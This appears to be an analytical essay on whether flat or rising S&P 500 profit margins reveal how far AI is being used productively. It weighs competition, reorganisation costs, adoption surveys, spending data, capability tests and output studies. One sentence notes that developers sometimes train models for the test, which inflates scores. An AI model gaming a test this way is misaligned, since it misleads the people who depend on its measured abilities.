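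The price falls much less if only one company has the new system. Suppose four manufacturers sell the $100 product and each starts with a 13% margin.

| Who has the AI system | Price | Margin of AI users | Margin of the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $100.00 | | 13.0% |
| One company | $99.48 | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| All four | $97.91 | 13.8% | |

The first company to adopt AI gains 2.2 points of margin, then loses most of that gain when its competitors catch up. An early adopter's wide margin is therefore partly a sign that AI has not yet spread through its industry. The medical device makers whose productivity gains seemed to last longer than their margin gains may be a real example of competitors catching up.

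The model's result depends on its assumption that demand is a straight line. Suppose instead that a 1% rise in price always reduces a company's sales by the same percentage, whatever the starting price. A company with no competitors then earns most by charging a fixed percentage over its cost, so it too would cut the price by 3% and keep a margin of 13%. Weak competition makes a company more likely to keep its savings from AI, but does not guarantee it.

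Employees can also keep part of the gain. The Boston Consulting Group surveyed about 12,000 frontline workers in 2026, and 42% said regular use of AI saved them eight hours a week, according to Rogelberg. Most said they had little or no guidance on how to use the time, and half were not spending it on more strategic work. Eight hours is a fifth of a 40-hour week, and workers estimating from memory may have overstated the savings. Whatever the true figure, saved time does not widen margins if workers spend it on something their employer can't sell.

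### What customers gain

Most of the value of new technology has historically gone to people other than its inventors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators captured only around 3% of the total benefit to society from major technological advances in the second half of the 20th century. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) cite his estimate in *What is Generative AI Worth?* because they find a similar pattern for chatbots.

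Researchers asked a sample of American adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money, picked at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve up to $500 is the average value of a month's access. In March 2026 the average was $124.50. Multiplying by 12 months and an estimated 115 million users gives a total benefit of $172 billion a year.

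For comparison, the researchers estimated worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025 at about $14 billion. In a similar calculation for 2024, Collis compared $97 billion of benefit to American users with about $7 billion of American revenue, so users received about 93% of the two combined.

The $172 billion depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. The median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion, close to what the suppliers earned. The average is the right figure for a total, but here it rests on a small group's answers to a hypothetical question. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. However, 12% of users refused even $500, so capping their value there probably understates what AI is worth to them.

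Later data suggest that the total is still growing. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates it at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% in a year. From July 2025 to March 2026, most of the growth came from users valuing AI more highly. After March, the average valuation fell slightly, and the total grew because more people were using AI.

These surveys show that AI can spread to 115 million people and create a great deal of value while adding little to company profits. The surveys don't measure how much of their savings S&P 493 companies pass on to customers. Most of the benefit the surveys count comes from people using chatbots directly, and some of that use could reduce company revenue. If a tenant uses a free chatbot to write a letter to a landlord instead of paying a lawyer, the tenant is better off and the law firm loses a sale.

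Nordhaus's 3% doesn't establish how much of the gain AI users will keep. It is an average over half a century, and companies that adopt a technology early may keep much more for a few years. But a company that buys the same AI as its competitors, on the same terms, has less protection from competition than an inventor with a patent.

### Reorganise first, profit later

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) presents a model of why productivity statistics can look poor while a major technology is spreading. Computers and AI are of little use by themselves. Companies also have to redesign their processes, train people and develop new products. This work takes up staff time and equipment straight away, but it produces mostly know-how, which national accounts measure poorly, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Years later, the know-how helps to produce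 goods and services that statisticians do count. Because they never counted the know-how as an input, productivity then appears to grow faster than it really does.

The effect can last a long time. In American data, correcting for this hidden investment in computer hardware and software raises productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. An earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), put the correction at 11.3% for the end of 2004, so the gap was still widening decades after offices had computers. That version also found a "small but growing" effect for AI.

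Something similar happens in company accounts. Accountants treat most spending on training and reorganisation as a cost of the year it occurs, even if the benefits last a decade. Suppose a company has revenue of $1 billion and an operating margin of 12%, and then reorganises its offices around AI.

| Year | Cost of reorganising ($ million) | Saving from AI ($ million) | Operating margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
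| 1 | 30 | 0 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 10.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 14.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 15.0% |

In the third year the margin is only half a point above where it started, even though AI is saving $15 million, or 1.5% of revenue. If four such companies adopted AI a year apart, their average margin in the year the last one adopted it would be 11.6%, slightly lower than if none had.

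The best evidence that real companies go through such a dip comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two Census Bureau surveys, for 2017 and 2021, that cover tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Among otherwise similar plants, those with AI use one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between plants) were 1.33% less productive. Profits also fell at first.

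The plants also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all of which a disruption would explain. About half of the productivity loss at older plants came from giving up well-structured management practices that had worked before. The losses were therefore mostly real, whereas the model of hidden investment describes a loss that exists mainly in the statistics. The distinction hardly matters for profit margins, because both kinds of cost reduce reported profit.

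Early adopters later grew faster. Employment rose by 0.8% over four years for each standard deviation of AI use, while overall manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Labour productivity at younger plants grew by about 2% more.

Those later gains come only from businesses that survived the dip, so they overstate what a company could expect when it adopts AI. Some plants may also have turned to AI because they were already in trouble, which would make the early loss look like an effect of AI. To deal with that, McElheran and colleagues used an instrument based on whether a lack of AI skills had held a plant back, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44%. They interpret this as the effect on businesses at the margin of adopting, and don't think it applies to digitally advanced ones. Even so, a loss of almost half is hard to believe, and the 1.33% estimate is a safer guide to the typical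 plant.

All of this happened before generative AI, and the performance data end in 2022. Installing a camera to inspect parts on an assembly line disrupts a factory more than a chatbot subscription disrupts an office. Kristina McElheran's summary, quoted by MIT Sloan, that "AI isn't plug-and-play" is probably truer of established manufacturers than of most offices.

Some office work seems to follow the same course. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, led a case study of Ricoh, a digital services company that gave AI the routine work of processing insurance claims. Ricoh paid consultants about $500,000 and spent $200,000 a month on AI fees, and the work cost three times as much as having employees do it by hand. Staff fell only from 44 to 39. Ricoh eventually tripled the division's productivity, but Cappelli told Fortune that it took "a hell of a long time".

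The J-curve fits almost any disappointing result, so it needs more support than flat margins alone. If margins are flat because companies are reorganising, there should be other signs, such as half-finished goods and robots in factories. The S&P 500 regressions, in which margins fell at low levels of AI use and rose at high ones, can't replace such signs because a few extreme losses may account for the dip.

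Many companies must also be in the dip for it to explain a flat average. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and that the share was far lower when weighted by how much AI each plant used. Slok writes that the S&P 493 is now "spending heavily on AI". If he is right, and much of the money is going on reorganisation, the dip could be hiding real gains. Nobody seems to have measured how much these companies spend on reorganisation, since consultants' fees and staff time don't appear as AI in their accounts.

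### How big would the gain be?

Even companies that have finished reorganising and keep much of the gain might have margins that look flat. The saving depends on how much of a company's revenue goes on pay:

saving as a share of revenue = pay as a share of revenue × fall in the labour needed for the same output

Goldman Sachs estimates that pay is 12% of revenue across the S&P 500 and 14% at the median company, as reported in *Stocks to benefit from slower wage growth, Goldman says* (2024). Tickmill's *Institutional Insight* (2025) gives the same figures. Goldman multiplies the number of employees by median pay, which leaves out what very highly paid staff earn above the median, so the true shares are probably higher.

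Executives who estimated AI's effect on labour productivity in 2025 reported an average gain of 1.8%. If each worker produces 1.8% more, a company needs about 1.77% less labour for the same output. The table shows how much that would save companies in different parts of the index, and how much they would gain if they kept half the savings.

| | Pay as a share of revenue | Saving, % of revenue | Margin gain if the company keeps half, points |
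| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial companies | 20% | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Information technology | 18% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Median company | 14% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Whole index | 12% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Consumer staples | 9% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Energy | 4% | 0.07 | 0.04 |

For the whole index, the gain is about 0.1 percentage points before tax, or 0.08 points of net margin. The net margin of the S&P 500 rose by about 0.8 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, excluding the paper gains at Alphabet and Amazon. AI's effect would have been a tenth of that rise, which looks like an ordinary quarterly move. The AI gain also took a year to build up, according to the executives, who may well have overstated it.

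This calculation counts only savings on pay. A company might also use AI to waste less material or to sell more, and materials and other purchases are a much larger share of most companies' costs than pay is. If AI cut those costs by 1%, the saving would be several times larger than the saving in the table. But executives who quantify AI's effects mostly talk about customer support and software development, where the main cost is pay.

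The saving also has to cover the cost of the AI. Goldman's upper limit for the cost of running AI models, 0.5% of the index's revenue, is more than double the 0.21% that the index would save on pay. At that cost, a company with the average pay bill would need AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% to break even.

The net cost is lower than that because AI often replaces other spending. About two-thirds of companies pay for AI out of existing budgets, most often those for software (18%) or labour (11%), according to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?*. Prices for a given quality of model also tend to fall. Still, if a company uses AI more each year and passes its savings on to customers, its growing use could narrow its margin.

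Goldman's forecasts imply effects of a similar size. It expects AI to add 0.4 points to growth in earnings per share in 2026 and 1.5 points in 2027. At a net margin of 14%, and with the number of shares unchanged, that would widen the index's margin by about 0.06 points in 2026 and another 0.2 points in 2027.

Goldman made those forecasts in December 2025, when it expected earnings per share to grow by 12% in 2026. Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb* (2026), published in May, doubles that growth to 24% but leaves the contribution from AI productivity unchanged, so AI productivity's share of the expected growth fell from about a thirtieth to a sixtieth. A forecast isn't evidence of what AI has done, but if a firm that is optimistic about AI expects its effect on margins in 2026 to be this small, the firm should expect margins outside technology to be roughly flat.

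Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech* notes that analysts' forecasts for the 493 had barely changed since the United States announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, and concludes that analysts expect no benefit from AI. But tariffs raise many companies' costs, so analysts could have raised their forecasts for AI and lowered them by as much for tariffs. Even without that offset, a boost of 0.4 points would be too small to notice on the chart.

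### Revenue per worker and the token bill

Competition can hide AI's effect on margins more easily than its effect on revenue per worker, so Slok's second measure is stronger evidence than his first. Suppose the $100 manufacturer spends $12 of its $87 unit cost on pay, and AI lets every worker produce 20% more. Pay per unit falls to $10 and the unit cost to $85. If the company keeps its percentage markup, the price falls to $97.70 and the margin stays at 13%. But each worker makes 20% more units, which sell for 2.3% less, so revenue per worker rises by about 17%. The same increase at the S&P 493 would raise revenue per worker from $550,000 to about $645,000, which would be obvious on Slok's chart.

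Flat revenue per worker is therefore real evidence against very large labour savings at most of these companies, but much weaker evidence against modest ones. A productivity gain of 1.8% would add at most $10,000 to the $550,000, and a change in the mix of companies or in the price index could easily hide that. Large gains at a few companies could also go unnoticed. If one company in ten had raised revenue per worker by 17%, the average would have risen by only about 1.7%.

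Companies might also use AI heavily without producing more per worker, because the time saved goes into better service or is lost. AI would still have spread, though investors would be right to be disappointed.

Companies' spending on AI, which depends on neither competition nor accounting, is the strongest evidence against deep use. The median company in the Ramp AI Index spent $12 per employee in July 2026. At that rate, it would spend $144 a year, or less than 0.03% of the $550,000 in revenue per worker at the 493. Companies in the top tenth spent $650 a month per employee, which is about 1.4% of the same revenue when annualized. If most of the S&P 500 used AI as intensively as that top tenth, the cost would be well above Goldman's limit of 0.5% of revenue.

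The spending data have gaps. The companies in Ramp's data differ from those in the S&P 500, and AI features bundled with office software may not show up as AI spending. Cheap models can do a lot of simple work for $12. But AI agents that carry out long tasks use far more tokens than a person asking a chatbot a few questions a day, so it would be hard to run many of them on that budget.

Slok's claim that mainstream companies are cutting back on tokens needs qualifying. Median spending in Ramp's data more than doubled between January and July, so either companies changed course in the autumn or he is describing a different group. A smaller bill also doesn't have to mean less use. In his June note he discussed model routing, in which software sends easy requests to cheap models and only hard ones to expensive models, and the possibility of token prices falling towards zero for most uses. A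 company that routed its requests well could halve its token bill while doing more work with AI.

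## What is better evidence, and when would margins become informative?

Analysts can directly measure most of the steps between a capable AI system and a reported profit. They can test what the systems do, count the companies that use them, track how heavily those companies use them, and count the output. Each measure has a different flaw, so it helps to use several together.

### What the systems can do

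A capability test gives an AI system a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) similarly estimated how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out work in many steps, finished research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

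The staff also changed what they delegated during those months, which could account for part of the rise. If agents finish 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, their success rate is about 23% when a quarter of the delegated tasks are easy and 46% when 72% are. Staff could therefore roughly double the success rate by learning what agents are good at and delegating more easy tasks, even if the agents didn't improve. A shift in sector mix can raise the average profit margin in the same way.

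Success rates are lower on some other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators could test it on only 218 of the 240 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

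The research group Epoch AI tested models on its employees' regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If a report is two-thirds right, somebody still has to find and fix the other third, so the model may save much less than two-thirds of the work.

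Hong and colleagues give three reasons why test scores run ahead of economic impact. Test designers often want to compare new models with older ones, not with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. The problem may be growing. The title of a November update from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

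Even an imperfect test is a better guide to capability than other companies' profits. OpenAI's success rate doubled between March and October, while the share of S&P 500 companies that quantified AI's contribution to earnings was 2% in both the first and second quarters.

### How many companies use AI

The official American figure comes from a Census Bureau survey that goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In late April 2026, 19.8% said yes. Yu and colleagues note that 23.0% in April expected to be using AI within six months. In the two weeks to 1 November, 25.0% used it, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, so adoption has run a little ahead of what businesses predicted.

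Other estimates are much higher or lower, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Period | What counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau, old question | October 2025 | A business used AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
| Census Bureau, new question | mid-November 2025 | A business used AI in any function | 17.3% |
| Census Bureau, new question | to 4 October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
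| Ramp AI Index | September 2026 | A business paid for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Central bank survey, American companies | November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives report that the company uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | May to June 2026 | Respondents report regular use in at least one function | nearly 90% |

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses about using AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", which would include a shop owner writing advertisements with a chatbot. The reported adoption rate jumped by seven percentage points within weeks, and almost all of that must come from the wording. Joining the two series would suggest that adoption had risen by 150% in a year. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a rise of 68% under the old question in the year to September 2025. Under the new question,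 adoption rose by 42% between mid-November and early October.

Small movements in the survey have misled people before. In September 2025, Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies" after the rate at companies with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer. The programmer Willison (2026) redrew the chart with newer data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the broader question, the rate at companies of that size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October.

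The bureau reworded the question again that month, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%. The new name may have confused a few respondents, but the rate had also fallen by 1.4 points in February with no change in wording, so a 0.4-point dip is not unusual.

The Census figure gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a national retailer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 had 32% of employees. The employee share is more relevant to the profits of large companies. Allen reports that about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably worked at companies that answered no to the Census survey, because managers don't always know what their staff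 use.

The Ramp AI Index has the advantage of recording payments, not opinions. Ramp provides payment cards to companies, and its index covers more than 85,000 businesses (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The index counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays an AI company. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample. Adoption depends much more on industry than on size, with software and publishing first and finance close behind (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026), so the index would overstate adoption if technology companies were overrepresented among the customers. The index also misses free chatbots and AI features inside other software, which lowers the rate, but not necessarily by the same amount.

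None of these adoption rates is a guide to profit. In the survey that ended on 4 October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. Yet health care was the only S&P 500 sector whose earnings were falling in the second quarter. The survey covers mostly doctors' offices, care homes and similar businesses, while the index covers drugmakers and insurers. Even so, an investor who used margins to rank sectors by AI use would have put health care near the bottom.

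### How much they use it

Time spent using AI is the simplest measure of how deeply it is used. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that about 3,000 American employees, surveyed separately, averaged 1.8 hours. If AI let those employees do 30% more in that time, they would produce about 1.4% more in a 40-hour week. Large gains in company accounts would be surprising at that level of use.

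Hours of human use are becoming a worse measure of AI use, because agents can work unattended. At OpenAI in October, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before, according to The Rundown AI. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $50,000 in a month of 21 working days. In July, companies in the top tenth of Ramp's data spent $650 per employee on AI, and the median company spent $12. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and running time doesn't prove that the work was useful, but the comparison gives some idea of how much more ordinary companies could use AI.

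Spending per employee covers agents as well as chatbots. Its flaw is that it combines use with price:

spending = tokens used × price per token

Median spending in Ramp's data rose by a factor of 2.4 between January and July. If the price per token had halved over the same months, token use would have risen by a factor of 4.8. If companies had moved to more expensive models, token use would have risen by less than a factor of 2.4.

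The combined revenue of AI suppliers is a broader measure of spending. A company that renews its contract every month presumably thinks the service is worth the price, and it has no reason to exaggerate. But total revenue can overstate use.

Sales through partners can be counted twice. Suppose an insurer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company passes $80 to the model's developer. Accounting rules may let the developer record the full $100 or only its $80, depending on who controls the service before it reaches the customer. An analyst who adds the developer's $100 to the cloud company's $100 counts $200 of revenue from $100 of use. Two developers with identical sales can also report different revenue because their contracts with partners differ.

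Some customers pay with their suppliers' money, as Anthropic may when it buys computing from its shareholder Alphabet. Similarly, on a smaller scale, if a start-up spends $10 million of its investors' money on a model and sells the resulting product for $4 million, the model's developer reports $10 million of revenue, but final customers have paid only $4 million.

AI suppliers' revenue also includes subscriptions that people buy for private use, and "annualised" revenue is often one month's sales multiplied by twelve. The most useful figures would be how much businesses outside the AI industry pay for AI out of their own income, counted once, and how many of them renew. Suppliers rarely publish these figures.

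Records of actual use are more direct evidence of the work people do with AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, sorts anonymised conversations with Claude by the job tasks in O*NET, the American database that Eisfeldt and colleagues also used to score companies' exposure. In the first edition, 37% of conversations concerned software and mathematical work. Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters in only 4%. The September 2025 edition also covered companies that connect Claude to their own software. In 77% of those records the user handed over a whole task, compared with about half in the chat application.

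These records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they cover only one supplier, whose users include many programmers, and they don't show whether anybody used the answer. Castellacci proposes counting individual AI applications and their purposes. The American federal government already keeps such an inventory of its own applications, with 3,611 entries, but listed companies don't have to publish anything like it.

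### What the work produces

Counting finished work avoids most of the problems with revenue because the count doesn't depend on prices. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Because some workers got the assistant before others, the researchers could use difference-in-differences. Access raised customer problems solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced workers and little gain among the best workers.

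If the company had passed the whole saving on to its clients, its margin would not have moved, but the count would still have risen by 15%. Such a study is limited because it covers one kind of work at one company. Managers may also give a new tool first to the teams most likely to benefit, a problem that random assignment solves. In experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, a randomly chosen group got access to an AI coding assistant. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate was imprecise.

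Self-reported time savings are a poor substitute for counts. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers worked on real programming tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Afterwards they thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower. Later tools are far better than the early-2025 ones they used, but that doesn't make people's impressions of their own speed more reliable. Castellacci describes an AI assistant that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought from the software company SAP and applied to its own archive of past projects. Coding errors fell by half, which is better evidence than the consultants' reports of saving about 90 minutes a day.

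For the whole economy, the nearest equivalent is output per hour, but it can't isolate AI's effect. It also changes when employers keep staff through a slump or hire ahead of a boom, and statisticians revise the figures for years.

Prices can supply what margins miss. Since a price equals the markup times input costs divided by efficiency, small changes follow this rule:

growth in efficiency ≈ growth in input costs + growth in markup − growth in price

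If wages and materials become 4% more expensive but a company raises its prices by only 1% and keeps the same markup, it must have become about 3% more efficient, even though its margin is flat. If AI is lowering costs and competition is making companies pass on the savings, prices should rise more slowly than input costs in the industries that use AI most.

Price indices can miss improvements in quality. William Nordhaus showed in the 1990s that ordinary price indices had overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of at least 900, because they tracked the prices of lamps and fuel rather than the price of the light itself. Statisticians now face the same problem with tax returns and legal contracts. If AI makes the service faster and better at the same fee, the true price has fallen, but an index that follows the fee won't show the fall.

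### When margins would be strong evidence

Profit margins would be much better evidence of AI's spread if they met five conditions at once. Each condition rules out an explanation for the margins that is unrelated to productive use of AI.

| Condition | What it removes |
| --- | --- |
| Operating margins rise, not only net margins | Gains on shares, lower taxes, cheaper debt |
| They rise at AI users, not AI suppliers | Spending on chips and data centres |
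| Within an industry, they rise most at the companies with the deepest measured use | Oil prices, sector mix, a good year for the industry |
| Those companies also produce more physical output per worker | Slower pay growth, purely financial cost cuts |
| Their prices rise no faster than those of similar companies | Pricing power, including pricing software |

Analysts need to measure how deeply a company uses AI before its results come in. Otherwise they may label it a deep user because it had a good year, as Morgan Stanley's analysts could have done. Spending records or usage logs from the previous year would be better evidence than companies' descriptions of themselves.

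Suppose this whole pattern is 30% likely if companies are making broad, productive use of AI, and 3% likely if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a reader who thought such use was 50% likely should raise that to 91% on seeing the pattern. The pattern's absence would be 70% likely in the first case and 97% likely in the second, a ratio of 0.72, which would lower 50% only to 42%. The pattern would therefore be strong evidence of broad, productive use, but its absence would be fairly weak evidence against it, because competition can keep margins flat however well AI works.

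The effect also has to be large enough to detect. Suppose researchers compare 100 large companies outside technology that use AI deeply with 100 that use it lightly. If one-year changes in operating margin have a standard deviation of about 3 points across companies, the difference between the two groups' average changes has a standard error of 3 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.42 points. For researchers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, it must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 1.2 points.

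At the median S&P 500 company, pay is 14% of revenue. If a company keeps half of what it saves, raising its margin by 1.2 points requires savings of 2.4% of revenue. That means using 17% less labour for the same output, so each worker would have to produce about 20% more. Executives reported an average productivity gain of 1.8% for 2025, which the study would probably not have detected. Savings on materials or a larger sample would lower the threshold. So would following companies for several years, as long as their gains lasted.

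Margin gains from AI may not last, because competitors can buy the same system. Margins are most informative after early adopters have paid for their reorganisation and before competitors catch up. That period could come at different times in different industries and could be short in some. It might be longer for KPMG, because competitors can buy the software behind its assistant from SAP but not KPMG's archive.

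### Capital's share of income

If AI replaced human labour on a very large scale, the effects would go far beyond the margins of early adopters. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus asked whether information technology was about to make growth accelerate without limit. He worked out what the years before such a change should look like and checked American data for the signs, including accelerating productivity growth, a faster rise in capital (machines, software and buildings) relative to output, and a rising capital share of national income, which is roughly the share that doesn't go to workers.

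The test depends on how easily capital can replace labour. In a common model, if K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour:

capital's share ÷ labour's share = constant × (K ÷ L)^ρ

The exponent ρ is positive if capital replaces labour easily and negative if the two mostly have to be used together. Suppose capital earns 35% of income, and the amount of capital per worker doubles. If ρ is 0.2, capital's share rises to 38%. If ρ is −0.25, it falls to 31%, because the extra machines are worth less without extra people to run them. Runaway growth from AI needs a positive ρ, so that capital, which companies can keep accumulating, does a growing share of the work and the limited supply of people stops holding back output.

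Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away. His data end before generative AI.

The fall in the American labour share in 2026 is in the direction the capital test requires, but markups, tariffs and depreciation can cause such a fall without speeding up growth. The productivity test is harder to pass by accident. A rising capital share over many years, together with faster growth in both productivity and the capital stock, would be serious evidence that AI was transforming the economy. An increase in market power would produce a rising capital share with ordinary productivity growth.

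### How forecasters should update

Record profits at chipmakers show that a great deal of money is going into computing, which developers use to train and run better models. A forecaster could reasonably expect faster AI progress from this, although data centre builders' spending plans give the same information earlier. Record margins across the index should raise estimates of productive AI use only slightly, and estimates of what AI can do hardly at all.

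How much a record margin should change a forecaster's confidence also depends on what they already know. Suppose rising spending per employee and evidence from several staggered rollouts have raised their confidence that companies are using AI productively from 50% to 70%. That 70% already reflects part of what a record margin could have added. If the remaining likelihood ratio is 1.05, the record raises their confidence to 71%.

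Flat margins at companies that use AI should barely change estimates of AI's capability, since tests measure that directly. But they lower the probability that these companies are saving very large amounts and keeping the savings for themselves. How much they should change estimates of AI use depends on the other measures.

| AI use per employee | Output per worker | Prices relative to input costs | Margins | Most likely explanation |
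| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | Rising | Falling | Flat | AI is spreading and customers receive the gain |
| Rising | Flat | Steady | Flat or falling | Companies are reorganising, or wasting money |
| Rising | Rising | Steady | Rising | AI is spreading and companies keep part of the gain |
| Flat | Flat | Rising | Rising | Pricing power |

Flat margins could still affect future AI capability by reducing investment. If AI users never earn enough from it to justify their bills, they will eventually spend less. Suppliers would then have less money, and less reason, to build the next generation of data centres, and models would improve more slowly. Cancelled contracts and falling AI spending per employee would appear well before a change in the average margin. Spending in Ramp's data was still rising up to July 2026.
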